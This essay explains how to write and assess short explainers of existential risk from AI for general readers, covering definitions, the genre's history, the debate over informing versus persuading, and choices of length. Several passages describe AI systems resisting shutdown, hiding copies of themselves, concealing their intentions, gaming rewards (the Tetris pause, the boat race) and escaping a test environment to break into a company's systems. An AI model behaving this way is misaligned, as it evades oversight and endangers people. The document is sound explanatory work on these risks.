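# Short Explainers of Existential Risk from AI: How to Write and Judge Them for General Readers

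## What these explainers are and where they came from

A short explainer of existential risk from AI gives people with no background in the subject a brief account, taking a few minutes, of why advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Bloggers, philosophers, nonprofits and news organisations have written them. The Center for AI Safety (2022), an American nonprofit, gave the genre a working definition in August 2022, when it announced $20,000 in prizes for new explainers.

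The Center asked for "publicly understandable" explainers, meaning ones that make sense to a person who has read no books or technical papers about AI safety and is unfamiliar with LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites that host much of the field's discussion. An explainer had to combine existing research and ideas from more than one source into a coherent whole. Original research did not count, and the organisers did not want a rewording of a single earlier work. They did not expect to agree with every claim in a winning entry, but they ruled out anything they believed false or misleading.

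The first half of this definition is broad enough to count a machine-learning engineer as a member of the public. Entrants could assume that their readers knew the mathematics of deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems, in which large networks of simple computing units learn from data), but not that they knew anything about AI safety. A piece for general readers has to work for people who know neither subject. The definition also leaves the purpose open. An explainer can be an overview, which sets out what people claim and how strongly others dispute it and leaves the verdict to the reader, or a pitch, whose author wants the reader to accept a conclusion or take an action.

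### The terms and the argument

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Newcomers miss the second half of that definition. In his book on such risks, *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that an AI takeover could leave everybody alive and still be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently given up control over their future.

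*Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. A single system that outdid the best chemists, programmers and diplomats at their own jobs would be superintelligent. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, was not, because it mastered only board games.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a system rewarded for closing customer complaints might learn to close them without answering them. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems. In Ord's illustration, a system hides thousands of copies of itself on badly secured computers around the world, so switching off the original does not stop it.

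News writers sometimes confuse misalignment with the behaviour it might cause. Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan (2026), in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press article that ABC News carried, explained misalignment as AI models acting without human authorization, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. A misaligned system might do these things because it has a goal its developers didn't intend. A reader who never hears about that goal will wonder why the company doesn't simply forbid the behaviour.

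*Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example to make weapons or seize power. Ortutay and Chan gave an example from September 2026, in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous.

Finally, *p(doom)* is a person's stated probability, such as 10%, that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure is unclear unless the person says what they mean by "doom". In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) warned readers of the news site Axios that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

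With these terms, the usual argument fits into three sentences. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed. Nobody yet knows how to make sure it would pursue the goals its makers intend. If it pursued other goals, it could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to stop it, and humanity might permanently lose control or die out.

That is an argument about misalignment. Misuse requires a different argument, in which people cause the harm, and writers disagree about which deserves the space. Ord put an AI system seizing control first because he found it the most plausible route, while noting that experts disagreed about this. Ortutay and Chan told their readers that for many AI researchers the danger lies in people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. A short piece that mixes the two arguments without distinguishing them is hard to follow, because an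 objection to one ("why would a machine want to kill us?") doesn't apply to the other.

### From blog essays to a 22-word sentence

Several of the best-known explainers predate ChatGPT by years. Tim Urban published a two-part essay, *The AI Revolution*, on his blog Wait But Why in 2015. Scott Alexander wrote a *Superintelligence FAQ* for his own blog in 2016, and in 2018 Kelsey Piper used the same question-and-answer format in a nine-question piece for Vox, a large news site. All three writers are still on the long reading list at AISafety.info, a website that produces introductory material on the subject. Its editors list corrections next to Urban's essay and warn that some of the older introductions could use an update. They give the example of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which contains little about modern deep learning.

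Ord's thirteen pages on AI show how even an admired explainer ages. One reader posted them in full on a forum, calling them the best way so far to introduce someone to the risk, and recommended printing them out. The basic argument, which has not dated, is that designers cannot write human values down in full, so a system trained to maximise a reward will end up with a flawed copy of them. Being switched off would reduce the system's reward, so it has an incentive to prevent that and to hide its intention until people can no longer resist.

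The facts around the reasoning have changed, though. Ord wrote that those who urged caution and those who played down the risk agreed that human-level AI was decades away. He also assured readers that no existing AI could do any of the things in his takeover story, which starts with a system getting onto the internet and breaking into poorly secured computers. Hall (2026) recounted in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to keep them offline and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. This is a long way from a takeover, but Ord's reassurance now needs a qualification.

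In 2022 the Center for AI Safety complained that newcomers might still need to read books or very long series of posts to find out why anyone was worried, and that some of the few strong short introductions were out of date. Alongside its prize for explainers, it released the results of a competition for brief arguments, which had drawn more than 800 entries. The organisers said openly that they wanted more people to take the subject seriously. They quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who remembered a time when human-level AI was "lunatic fringe" and colleagues rolled their eyes and walked off. They hoped a deliberate effort could earn AI safety the kind of acceptance that AI itself had gained through a decade of progress.

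In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence public statement, which said that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, as with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. NPR (2023) reported that hundreds of technology executives and scientists signed it. Anthropic's chief executive was one of them (NPR, 2025). The statement is 22 words long and gives no reasons, so it is not an explainer, but it settled a question that earlier writers had needed paragraphs to address. Ord had to rebut the charge that concern about extinction was a fringe view among people who worked in AI. After 2023 a writer could point to the signatures and move on to whether the signatories were right.

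The best-known argument for existential risk from AI in 2025 was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states both the conclusion and the condition. Kaste (2025) covered the dispute over this risk for public radio in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, and had to explain p(doom) in a sentence.

Sceptics wrote for the same general readers that year. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a five-minute opinion piece in *Scientific American*, Vermeer (2025) argued that causing human extinction would be much harder than people suppose. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but ranks other harms from AI as more urgent. Vermeer disputed the last step of the book's argument, from a hostile AI to the death of everyone. The Brookings commentary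 disagrees with the book mainly about priorities, so a reader could accept all three sentences of the usual argument and still agree with the commentary.

### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development.

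Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes all three men, whose claims differ. Coxon described other people's views, saying that those building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and express more fear in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), called Coxon correct and added his own estimate of the risk, a more than 10% chance within the next decade. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get there. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising highly capable AI, spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within the next few years,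 and said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

The warnings contain three time spans, one probability, and one claim that covers more than extinction. Later accounts lost much of this detail. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* carries a summary saying that Anthropic as a company believes AI could kill all humans within a decade, though Hubinger had marked the ten-year figure as his personal view. Scribner instead weakened the warning, writing that the researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which is much weaker than one in ten. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, changed "not clearly on track" to a flat statement that the company was not on a path to a plan. The same article is careful about Coxon's complaint, which was that the companies' safety work is inadequate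 to the pressure they are under, and that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He never called the safety work fake. Stanciuc also dates Hubinger's reply to the following day, while VandeHei and Allen have everyone posting on one night, though time zones may explain the difference. An explainer that cites these warnings should go back to the wording of the posts.

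Not everyone accepted the warnings. VandeHei and Allen reported critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the dominant firms. Coxon had anticipated this charge and denied that it was a marketing stunt. Some security specialists accepted that the incidents had happened but doubted the interpretation. Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents that better practice might address, though he declined to predict the future.

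A plainer problem with the posts was that they gave almost no account of how an AI system would come to kill anybody. They established only that some well-placed people were frightened. VandeHei and Allen urged readers to take the warnings seriously but also called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon seems to have seen this problem himself. He wrote later that month that he needed to work on telling people exactly how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as Ortutay and Chan reported.

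Newsrooms tried to fill this gap with explainers. Scribner's appeared on Axios about six hours after the site's report on the posts and divided the danger into two broad paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. By 15 September NPR had published *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), with a summary line that put the public's questions briefly: "But could it happen? And if so, how?" Scripps News followed on 17 September with *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). The Associated Press article came out on 23 September, and David Pogue covered the subject for *CBS Sunday Morning* on 27 September in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

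This evidence is only an indirect measure of demand, since it shows what editors thought people wanted. Still, the audience has clearly changed since 2022. The Center for AI Safety had been concerned with technologists, researchers and policymakers. Brumfiel's piece ran on the website of a public radio station in Columbus, Ohio, and Brown's ran on the website of a television station in San Diego. Few visitors to either site have probably read LessWrong, and even fewer probably know any deep learning.

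Someone writing the next explainer for those visitors makes a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The writer first chooses the reader and the purpose, because an overview and a pitch need different material, and then the length and format. Next, the writer must choose which steps of the argument to include, what order to put them in, and how to word them so that a newcomer will not misread them. It makes sense to decide which experts to cite, whether to print anyone's estimate of the odds, and how much room to give objections only after the argument is in place. Experiments on readers can correct some of the writer's guesses. The last decision is whether the finished piece is good enough to publish.

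## Deciding who the reader is and whether to inform or persuade

After Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, a user asked on LessWrong for an article and a video on existential risk from AI, each taking about 15 minutes, to send to people who knew nothing about it. The user wanted parents and, ideally, grandparents to be able to follow them, but would accept ones that an ordinary student at an average university could follow, or at least one studying science or engineering. At least one article had to be outside LessWrong, because the site puts some people off.

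The obvious candidates all had faults. Yudkowsky and Soares had written a book, which was too long. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, was mostly forecasting, and the user worried that as it aged, readers would stop trusting even the sound parts. The user also wanted links for readers like their 13-year-old self, who would happily have read a million words. Links are a sensible way to serve two readers with one page, since the grandparent can ignore them, but they don't help much when readers differ in what they already know or what they can do about the problem.

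### What each reader brings

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety ran a competition for short arguments to persuade policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. The organisers described each group. A policymaker might not know the latest advances, and would care about the effects on society and which policies would help. An executive probably knew what the newest systems could do but not how they worked, and would be thinking about which projects to fund and whom to hire. A researcher knew deep learning thoroughly, might have heard talk of extinction without being moved to act, and would want to know what to work on. The organisers expected writers to struggle if they addressed all three groups at once.

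It is easy to misjudge what machine-learning researchers will find compelling. In a 2022 pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences rated eight AI safety introductions for how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. They preferred technical pieces by fellow researchers. Essays and talks that people in the AI safety community admire did badly, with a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in last place. The researchers complained of philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. The sample was tiny, and everyone read the pieces in the same order. A commenter noted that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, so the researchers may have disliked the subject as much as the style.

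Readers who are skilled in machine learning may still not know the argument for existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to AI safety. A writer can assume these readers know how a neural network learns, but still has to explain why anyone is worried.

Many lawmakers know little about AI. Leticia García Martínez met UK parliamentarians on behalf of a campaign group between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office can read up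 on AI.

An MP may have about as much background knowledge as the LessWrong user's grandparents, but an MP who takes a position has to defend it to colleagues and constituents. García Martínez therefore recommends lines that a listener can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", which means that developers train these systems on data and don't write their abilities line by line. She found that a dense argument could persuade people in the room and still be useless to them a week later.

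A writer addressing policymakers can also use frameworks they already know. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) sorts AI risks by threat, vulnerability and consequence, a scheme common in national security work. This saves officials some effort, but general readers would have to learn the scheme first, which would make an explainer for them longer and harder.

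The choice of reader also limits what the writer can reasonably ask for. A lawmaker can sign a statement or sponsor a bill, an executive can move money, and a researcher can change projects. Most visitors to a television station's website can do none of these things. A writer who wants them to act has to give them a task they can do, as Torres (2026) does with a kit for volunteers willing to meet their legislators. Otherwise, a closing call to "act now" mostly leaves them worried. These readers can still vote and follow the news with better understanding, and for that they need to know what the experts disagree about.

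General readers often get an explainer from someone they know, so the writer also has to think about the person sharing it. In *Community Feedback Request*, the AISafety.info team said it was writing for a reasonably smart member of the public, but wanted something that visitors would be eager to share with friends, family and co-workers. The team gave "talking about AI doom to family is weird" as an example of useful criticism. An EA Forum user had similarly struggled to raise the subject with friends and co-workers without seeming obsessive. Whoever forwards an explainer is vouching for it, and will probably be more comfortable doing so if the recipient can disagree with it and still find it fair.

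### Telling an overview from a pitch

A writer can give any of these readers an overview or a pitch. Every sentence in either can be accurate, but the writer chooses the material differently. The Oxford philosopher Rebecca Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, calls communication persuasive when the communicator selects reasons in order to produce a particular belief, decision or action. Someone who sets out to inform also has to select, but chooses what the recipient would consider relevant, given the recipient's own values, and wants the recipient to understand the subject accurately, whatever they then decide.

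Readers can't see a writer's intentions. They can look for some outward marks.

| What to check | Overview | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the arguments | People from more than one side, or someone with no stake in the verdict | People who already want the reader to accept the conclusion |
| Objections | The strongest ones appear, in a form that their supporters would recognise | They are absent, or only the easy ones appear |
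| Doubt | The writer marks which steps are uncertain | The writer sounds equally sure of every step |
| Ending | The reader gets an account of the disagreement | The writer asks for agreement, a signature, money or a vote |

Several signs together show more reliably than any one sign whether an explainer is meant to inform or persuade. An advocate can write a fair overview, and Brown allows people who inform to make recommendations, because many readers want to know what a public health professional would advise. Torres's kit is very clearly meant to persuade, since it includes a one-page cheat sheet with memorable phrases, replies to common pushback and "the ask". Sceptics also write to persuade, as Vermeer does in an opinion piece.

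The word "inform" is a poor guide to whether a text informs or persuades. ControlAI, the group that García Martínez worked for, says it focuses on informing lawmakers, and on the same page says it briefs them on the need to prohibit superintelligence globally. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) also describes informing lawmakers "without mincing words", and says 279 had been briefed by March 2026. By the criteria in the table, these briefings are pitches, and ControlAI is open about what it wants.

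Informing and persuading also need different measures of success. García Martínez counts supporters, and reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed the campaign. An overview succeeds if readers understand the evidence and have good reason to trust it, even if they reject the conclusion.

### The 2022 arguments competition

The fullest public dispute over whether to inform or persuade began with the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Arguments Competition in the spring of 2022. The organisers offered $20,000 for short arguments that the risk was real and important. Entrants could write paragraphs or "one-liners" of up to 25 words, and could adapt other people's words with credit. The judges would reward both effectiveness and soundness, and misleading arguments were not allowed. The organisers intended to test the best entries on each of their three audiences and use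 them in later outreach. Their sample one-liners included the claim that inventing machines smarter than people was playing with fire.

Many of the 800-odd entries came from existing work. One was about a program trained to play Tetris that paused the game just before losing, so that it never lost. Another, for policymakers, was an average expert estimate of the chance of extinction, with a question mark next to the figure. A third was the claim that anyone who wasn't worried must believe either that AI progress would stop or that code would stop having bugs. Twenty-nine volunteers helped sort the entries, and the Center's staff then reviewed and fact-checked the selection. In August they released about 80 arguments, roughly the top tenth, and split the prizes unevenly among them. They declined to rank the 80, saying that they lacked the data and that the best argument depends on the audience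 and the point being made. They also warned that outreach can do harm, and asked anyone planning to use the arguments in public to contact them first.

By then the competition had caused an argument on LessWrong. One reader complained that it paid for arguments designed to convince, whether or not they were true, that it paid for only one side, and that it asked for one-liners. The reader conceded that it might be worth doing anyway, and meant the complaint to slightly discourage people from doing this sort of thing lightly.

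A site rule supported the complaint. *1/9/2018 Update Frontpage Views* (2018), a notice about how the site worked, said that personal blogs were the place for "calls to action that are trying to persuade rather than explain". By 2022, front-page posts had to be attempts to explain. The moderators had put the competition on the front page without much thought, and they moved it to the personal blogs after the complaint. The reader who had complained admitted that the post only asked others for persuasive writing and did not itself try to persuade, but thought that the principle obviously applied. The reader did not take the move as a judgement that the competition would do more harm than good.

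Its defenders gave several answers. The organisers said they wanted arguments that were both sound and effective. Other readers said the aim was to spread a conclusion already reached, so there was no debate in which to be fair, and that every movement employs people to write slogans. Someone replied that movements also cast out dissidents, and nobody takes this as a reason to copy them. Another defender argued that if the world really is in danger and patient reasoning hasn't persuaded enough people, it would be strange to refuse methods that work.

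The organisers' answer deals with half of the complaint. Fact checkers can catch a doubtful figure like the one with the question mark. They have a harder time with the line about bugs, which offers a false choice rather than a false statistic. A person can expect both faster progress and plenty of bugs and still doubt that bugs will kill everyone. Checking individual entries also can't fix a collection in which every entry supports the same conclusion. Brown makes this point about health campaigns, where selectively chosen true reasons can mislead people about the evidence as a whole. The 25-word limit made this one-sidedness worse because it leaves no room for both a claim and the best objection to it.

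The reply about spreading a conclusion depends on the conclusion being sound. One participant argued that the competition needn't be symmetrical because opinion in the community wasn't evenly divided. That is reasonable for people inside the community, who know how it reached its view, but the intended readers were outside it and couldn't tell whether the conclusion had survived scrutiny or was just one that a group of friends happened to share.

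The more useful part of the exchange was about what to reward instead. The original critic suggested fast, memorable communication. A second reader asked how a judge would grade that, whereas persuasion is easy to grade by showing people the argument and seeing how far their concern moves on a five-point scale. A third reader proposed a version of the "intellectual Turing test", in which people describe a view they don't hold and try to pass for someone who holds it. After the explanation, readers would take a multiple-choice quiz on what a person worried about AI would say. This looks like the best idea in the thread because a reader can pass the quiz without being convinced. The third reader's one reservation was that some people would lose interest before they had learned enough to take it.

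Others wanted to give half of the money to arguments against AI risk. One supporter thought this might even win over more sceptics, because they could see the best arguments from their own side. An opponent objected that the organisers would be paying for polished rhetoric on both sides, and that the effects might cancel out. One reply was that they would cancel only if being right gave an argument no advantage. Someone also suggested spending part of the prize money on refutations of the arguments that entrants posted. The organisers said they might open the competition to both sides, but in August they released a collection of arguments for the importance of AI safety.

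Their next prize, the bounty for explainers, addressed some of the criticism by asking for digests of several sources instead of slogans. But the Center's list of hoped-for entries still began with summaries that "lay out a case for the overall importance of AI safety". Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, went further in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. It gave a $37,500 second prize to an essay that put the chance of deceptive alignment (an AI system behaving well in training so that it can pursue other goals later) at under 1% by default, and $25,000 to one that called a particular way of building AI "probably existentially safe". The judges said they didn't endorse everything in the winning entries. These long essays were of little use to a newcomer, but the prizes show that an organisation worried about AI can pay for good arguments against its own worry.

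### What later writers said they were doing

The AISafety.info team wanted its short and longer introductions to suit a general audience, be concise and non-combative, and give "a frank presentation of our beliefs". The last aim is more candid than a promise of neutrality, because readers learn whose beliefs they are getting. Being non-combative affects only the tone, and a polite writer can still leave out everything inconvenient. The team's summary of the short version reports that experts argue over whether people will lose control of AI, but then says without qualification that humanity does not have a plan.

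Linch Zhang published a four-step case for worrying about AI catastrophe in February 2026. A reader who was trying to write a refutation praised its moderation, pointing out that the last step claimed only that things "can" end badly. Zhang answered that he had deliberately dropped many of his usual hedges because he thought people would enjoy the piece more without them. An explainer should leave readers about as confident as its writer is. By that standard, cutting a stray "I think" or "it seems to me" is defensible because it tells a reader little, but cutting real doubts is not. Zhang kept several of his, including that he couldn't say whether vastly superhuman AI was three years away or thirty.

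Zhang's reasons for leaving out one danger show how informing and persuading can mix in practice. A reader had suggested mentioning the danger that a few people might control very powerful and perfectly obedient AI. Zhang left it out partly because he guessed that most people already distrusted the idea of technology executives with that much power, and partly because he was worried about length. Someone writing an overview could give either reason. But he also feared, as a campaigner would, that the image of a villainous chief executive would overshadow his other messages.

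### When persuasion is honest and when balance misleads

Brown mainly criticizes persuasion that looks like information, which she calls "sneaky". For example, a leaflet on cancer screening might give the large, frightening total of deaths from a cancer but leave out how little screening may reduce the reader's own chance of dying from it. A poster that shames drunk drivers is at least openly persuasive. When it isn't clear what readers expect, Brown recommends erring towards balance, because it is worse to mislead someone who expects honesty than to be honest with someone who expects a sales pitch. Explainers about AI often look like reference material, with questions and answers, links and a calm tone, so one written to persuade needs a label near the top that makes its purpose clear.

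Labelling a piece as persuasion doesn't always make persuasion a good idea. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, suggest that persuasion is easier to justify when the risk is large and when one person's behaviour endangers others, and harder to justify when the evidence is uncertain. These considerations conflict for existential risk from AI, because the possible harm is enormous and would fall on everybody, but its probability is disputed. A writer who argues only from the size of the harm assumes a probability that the reader has yet to accept.

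Oxman and colleagues also say that before trying to persuade, health authorities should be confident that most well-informed people would agree with their reasons for doing so. A pitch for taking the risk seriously might meet this condition, given how many researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement. A pitch for the view that extinction is nearly certain would not, and one for a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be less likely to meet it than one for more safety research. Oxman and colleagues also want the justification to be public and the evidence undistorted. García Martínez adds that people who believe humanity faces extinction help nobody by hiding that belief behind a milder concern, as cautious campaigners sometimes do.

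Balanced texts can be less persuasive, as writers of pitches rightly point out. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared responses to persuasive and balanced texts among people in the UK. When the subject was COVID-19 vaccines, readers overall trusted the two texts about equally, and their intention to get vaccinated didn't differ. When it was a new nuclear power plant, they trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text were more supportive of nuclear power. On both subjects, people who started out doubtful or neutral found the balanced text more trustworthy. These results may not carry over to AI. If they do, a pitch might win more immediate agreement, while an overview would earn more trust from readers who start out doubtful or neutral.

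An overview can also mislead. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied how to communicate evidence, warned against both cherry-picking and "false balance", which means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. In an explainer about AI, this happens most easily when the writer treats the whole argument as one question with two sides. It is a matter of record that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and writing "some people say" would make it sound doubtful. There is real dispute about whether a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone, so stating it as fact would make it sound settled. Presenting only a person who is sure of doom and a person who is sure of safety is also false balance, because it leaves out everyone whose view falls between theirs. A writer can avoid these mistakes by judging each step of the argument separately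 and expressing as much doubt about it as the evidence warrants.

Some writers will want to inform and persuade in the same piece. These aims conflict little when the evidence is overwhelming. Oxman and colleagues give the example of the measles vaccine, where clear information may be enough to persuade parents. Presenting both sides of AI risk doesn't rule out persuasion either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event raised their estimates of the risk after a talk and a two-sided conversation. So a writer can state their view at the start, present the case and the best objections by the rules of an overview, and end with a recommendation that readers can recognize as one.

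This works until the writer meets a strong objection that they can't answer. Leaving it out would make the recommendation more convincing, but the reader needs to know about it. The piece is still an overview with an opinion attached if it includes the objection at full strength, but a writer who cuts the objection has written a pitch and should label it as one at the top.

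## Choosing the length and the format

The LessWrong user who wanted something to send to grandparents asked for an article of about 15 minutes, which is roughly 3,600 words at the average adult reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. Reading aloud is slower, at an average of 183, so a 15-minute video fits about 2,700 words of narration. People new to the idea of superintelligence will probably need longer than these averages suggest, because they will stop to think or go back a paragraph.

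Real explainers vary far more than that. The shortest text in the table below is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and the longest is *The Problem* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI also publishes a short summary of its position, the *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*. The texts in between include Brumfiel's news article for NPR, an AI safety researcher's 2025 talk to fellow alumni at a college reunion, the short introduction from AISafety.info, and Duncan Sabien's *Deadly by Default* (2024), an essay for smart high-school students and anyone older. The table also lists a video that the YouTube channel Rational Animations made with ControlAI.

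| Piece | Form | Words | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | One sentence | 22 | 0.1 |
| MIRI's *Briefing* | Short claims with links | 780 | 3 |
| Reunion talk | Talk | 1,100 | 6–9 spoken |
| Brumfiel | News article | 1,339 | 6 |
| Rational Animations | Video | 2,300 | 13 spoken |
| AISafety.info, short version | Narrative essay | Just over 3,000 | 13 (label: 16) |
| *Deadly by Default* | Essay in 11 sections | 8,000 | 34 (label: 25–45) |
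| MIRI's *The Problem* | Essay in five parts | – | Label: 39 |

The labels are the publishers' own estimates, and the other times are word counts divided by Brysbaert's average reading speeds. The word count for AISafety.info comes from a development copy titled *A case for AI safety*. The site's 16-minute label seems to be based on a speed of about 200 words a minute. Sabien's range of 25 to 45 minutes matches the spread of adult reading speeds almost exactly. A range is also better for slow readers than a single figure, since a slow reader told to expect 34 minutes may give up at 40.

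### What fits and what drops out first

The 2023 statement is too short to give reasons for its claim, so it has been most useful inside longer explainers. MIRI, AISafety.info and Rational Animations all quote it, then explain the reasons in thousands of words.

A three-minute explainer has room for reasons but hardly any evidence for them. MIRI's two texts make a good comparison because they come from the same organisation. The first of the five key points in *The Problem* is that AI progress won't stop at the human level. MIRI supports it with two examples. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went in three days from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human, and transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The *Briefing* leaves this step out. It defines artificial superintelligence, gives a rough date for it, and moves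 on to how little developers understand their own systems. A reader who doubts that machines can get far beyond people will find nothing there to change their mind. About half of the *Briefing* covers why and how governments should delay superintelligence, and MIRI evidently valued that more than the missing step.

The reunion talk is only a little longer, but its speaker used the time differently, presenting five propositions, a conclusion, and an account of how AI that does AI research might speed up its own improvement. The speaker also had time to express doubt, calling their estimate of a 10% or higher chance of extinction a gut feeling and saying that getting an AI to prioritise the intended goals was probably not a hard computer science problem. The talk left out other people's research and had no programme for governments.

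At 3,000 words, AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* has room to define its terms and illustrate most of the steps in its argument. It describes a game-playing AI that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting power-ups because that scored more points, and an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to keep its owner supplied with coffee. It gives about 30 words, or 1% of the article, to people who disagree, saying that some think human-level AI is decades away and others think people can control it like any other technology. Lack of space can't explain this, since the coffee story alone takes more than a hundred words, and another story, about an AI told to reduce global conflict, takes about as many.

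Even an 8,000-word explainer has to leave things out. Sabien makes ten points in about 800 words each, which is the length of MIRI's whole *Briefing*. Each point ends by answering at least one common objection, such as that developers will simply stop before they build anything dangerous. But Sabien declines to discuss specific policies, despite wanting governments to act, and a postscript warns that none of the ten points is argued in full and that a flaw in a brief summary doesn't show that the claim is false. *Public Explainer on AI as an Existential Risk*, a 20-minute piece, opens with a similar warning that it puts digestibility ahead of technical precision. These notices are worth copying because they take a sentence and tell a sceptical reader where to look for the stronger version.

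To stay short, these examples cut evidence first and the views of informed people who disagree soon after. Whether they keep advice on what to do depends on the writer's purpose. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, a short campaign page, still offers visitors an action that takes less than two minutes. An overview should cut the policy programme or a second illustration first, because its readers can manage without those but can't judge the argument without some evidence and the best objection.

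A reasonable plan for a six-minute overview of 1,400 words might be 200 words for the terms, 600 for the argument, 200 for evidence, 300 for two objections and 100 for further reading. Having a plan before drafting matters more than the exact split. Without one, writers tend to spend 300 words on the opening anecdote and only a sentence on the objections.

### What objections cost

A writer can state an objection fairly and give one reply in 150 words. Answering ten objections at that length would add 1,500 words, or a little over six minutes of reading. AISafety.info's short version would grow by about half, and MIRI's *Briefing* would almost triple in length.

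Writers can use fewer words to answer doubts, but the replies are weaker. Rational Animations answered two doubts in about 140 words altogether. The first was that AI systems aren't really thinking. It replied that what matters is which tasks they can do, and that reply works at this length. The second was that progress will stall. It replied mainly that people have repeatedly predicted this and been wrong, which is a fair point about the forecasters but doesn't show that progress won't stall.

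Someone who replied to AISafety.info's request for feedback said that people have so many different objections that an article answering them all would be too long for people to finish, but leaving out someone's pet objection would mean not persuading that person. The AISafety.info team agreed that the balance was hard to strike.

The second half of the dilemma is mostly a problem for pitches, since an overview can succeed without persuading anyone. An overview fails if it omits the objections that informed critics consider strongest, but there are far fewer of those than pet objections. Sceptical writers are short of space too. Vermeer's five-minute opinion piece had room for about 1,200 words, so he also had to choose which replies to his argument to answer.

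Another reason not to answer a tenth objection is that the answer helps only readers who have that objection and are still reading. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a forum post about how to value viewing time, quotes Michael Dickens's suspicion that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Dickens was guessing, but the same is plausible for text.

### A long note that people did read

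Michael Tontchev's introduction to AI risk is a counterexample to the first half of the dilemma. He spent two months on it and shared it with colleagues at Meta. In the public version, *Outreach success* (Tontchev, 2023), he explains that it is long because the subject is controversial and readers deserve the best version of the argument, and he suggests reading it in parts. One colleague wrote to him that life now had two states, before reading the document and after. When the forum user JakubK asked for good overviews of AI risk, Tontchev replied that the document had received more than 300 reactions and that people had told him it convinced them to switch to working on alignment.

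Some people will finish a long piece, and a few may change careers because of it, but Tontchev's note is weak evidence about how length affects readers in general. People who give up halfway rarely tell the author, and Tontchev doesn't report how many colleagues opened the note. The readers worked at a large technology company and got the note from a coworker, so they had more background and more reason to persist than visitors to a television station's website would. There was also no shorter version for comparison, so we can't tell whether the note succeeded because of its length or in spite of it.

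### Putting material in layers

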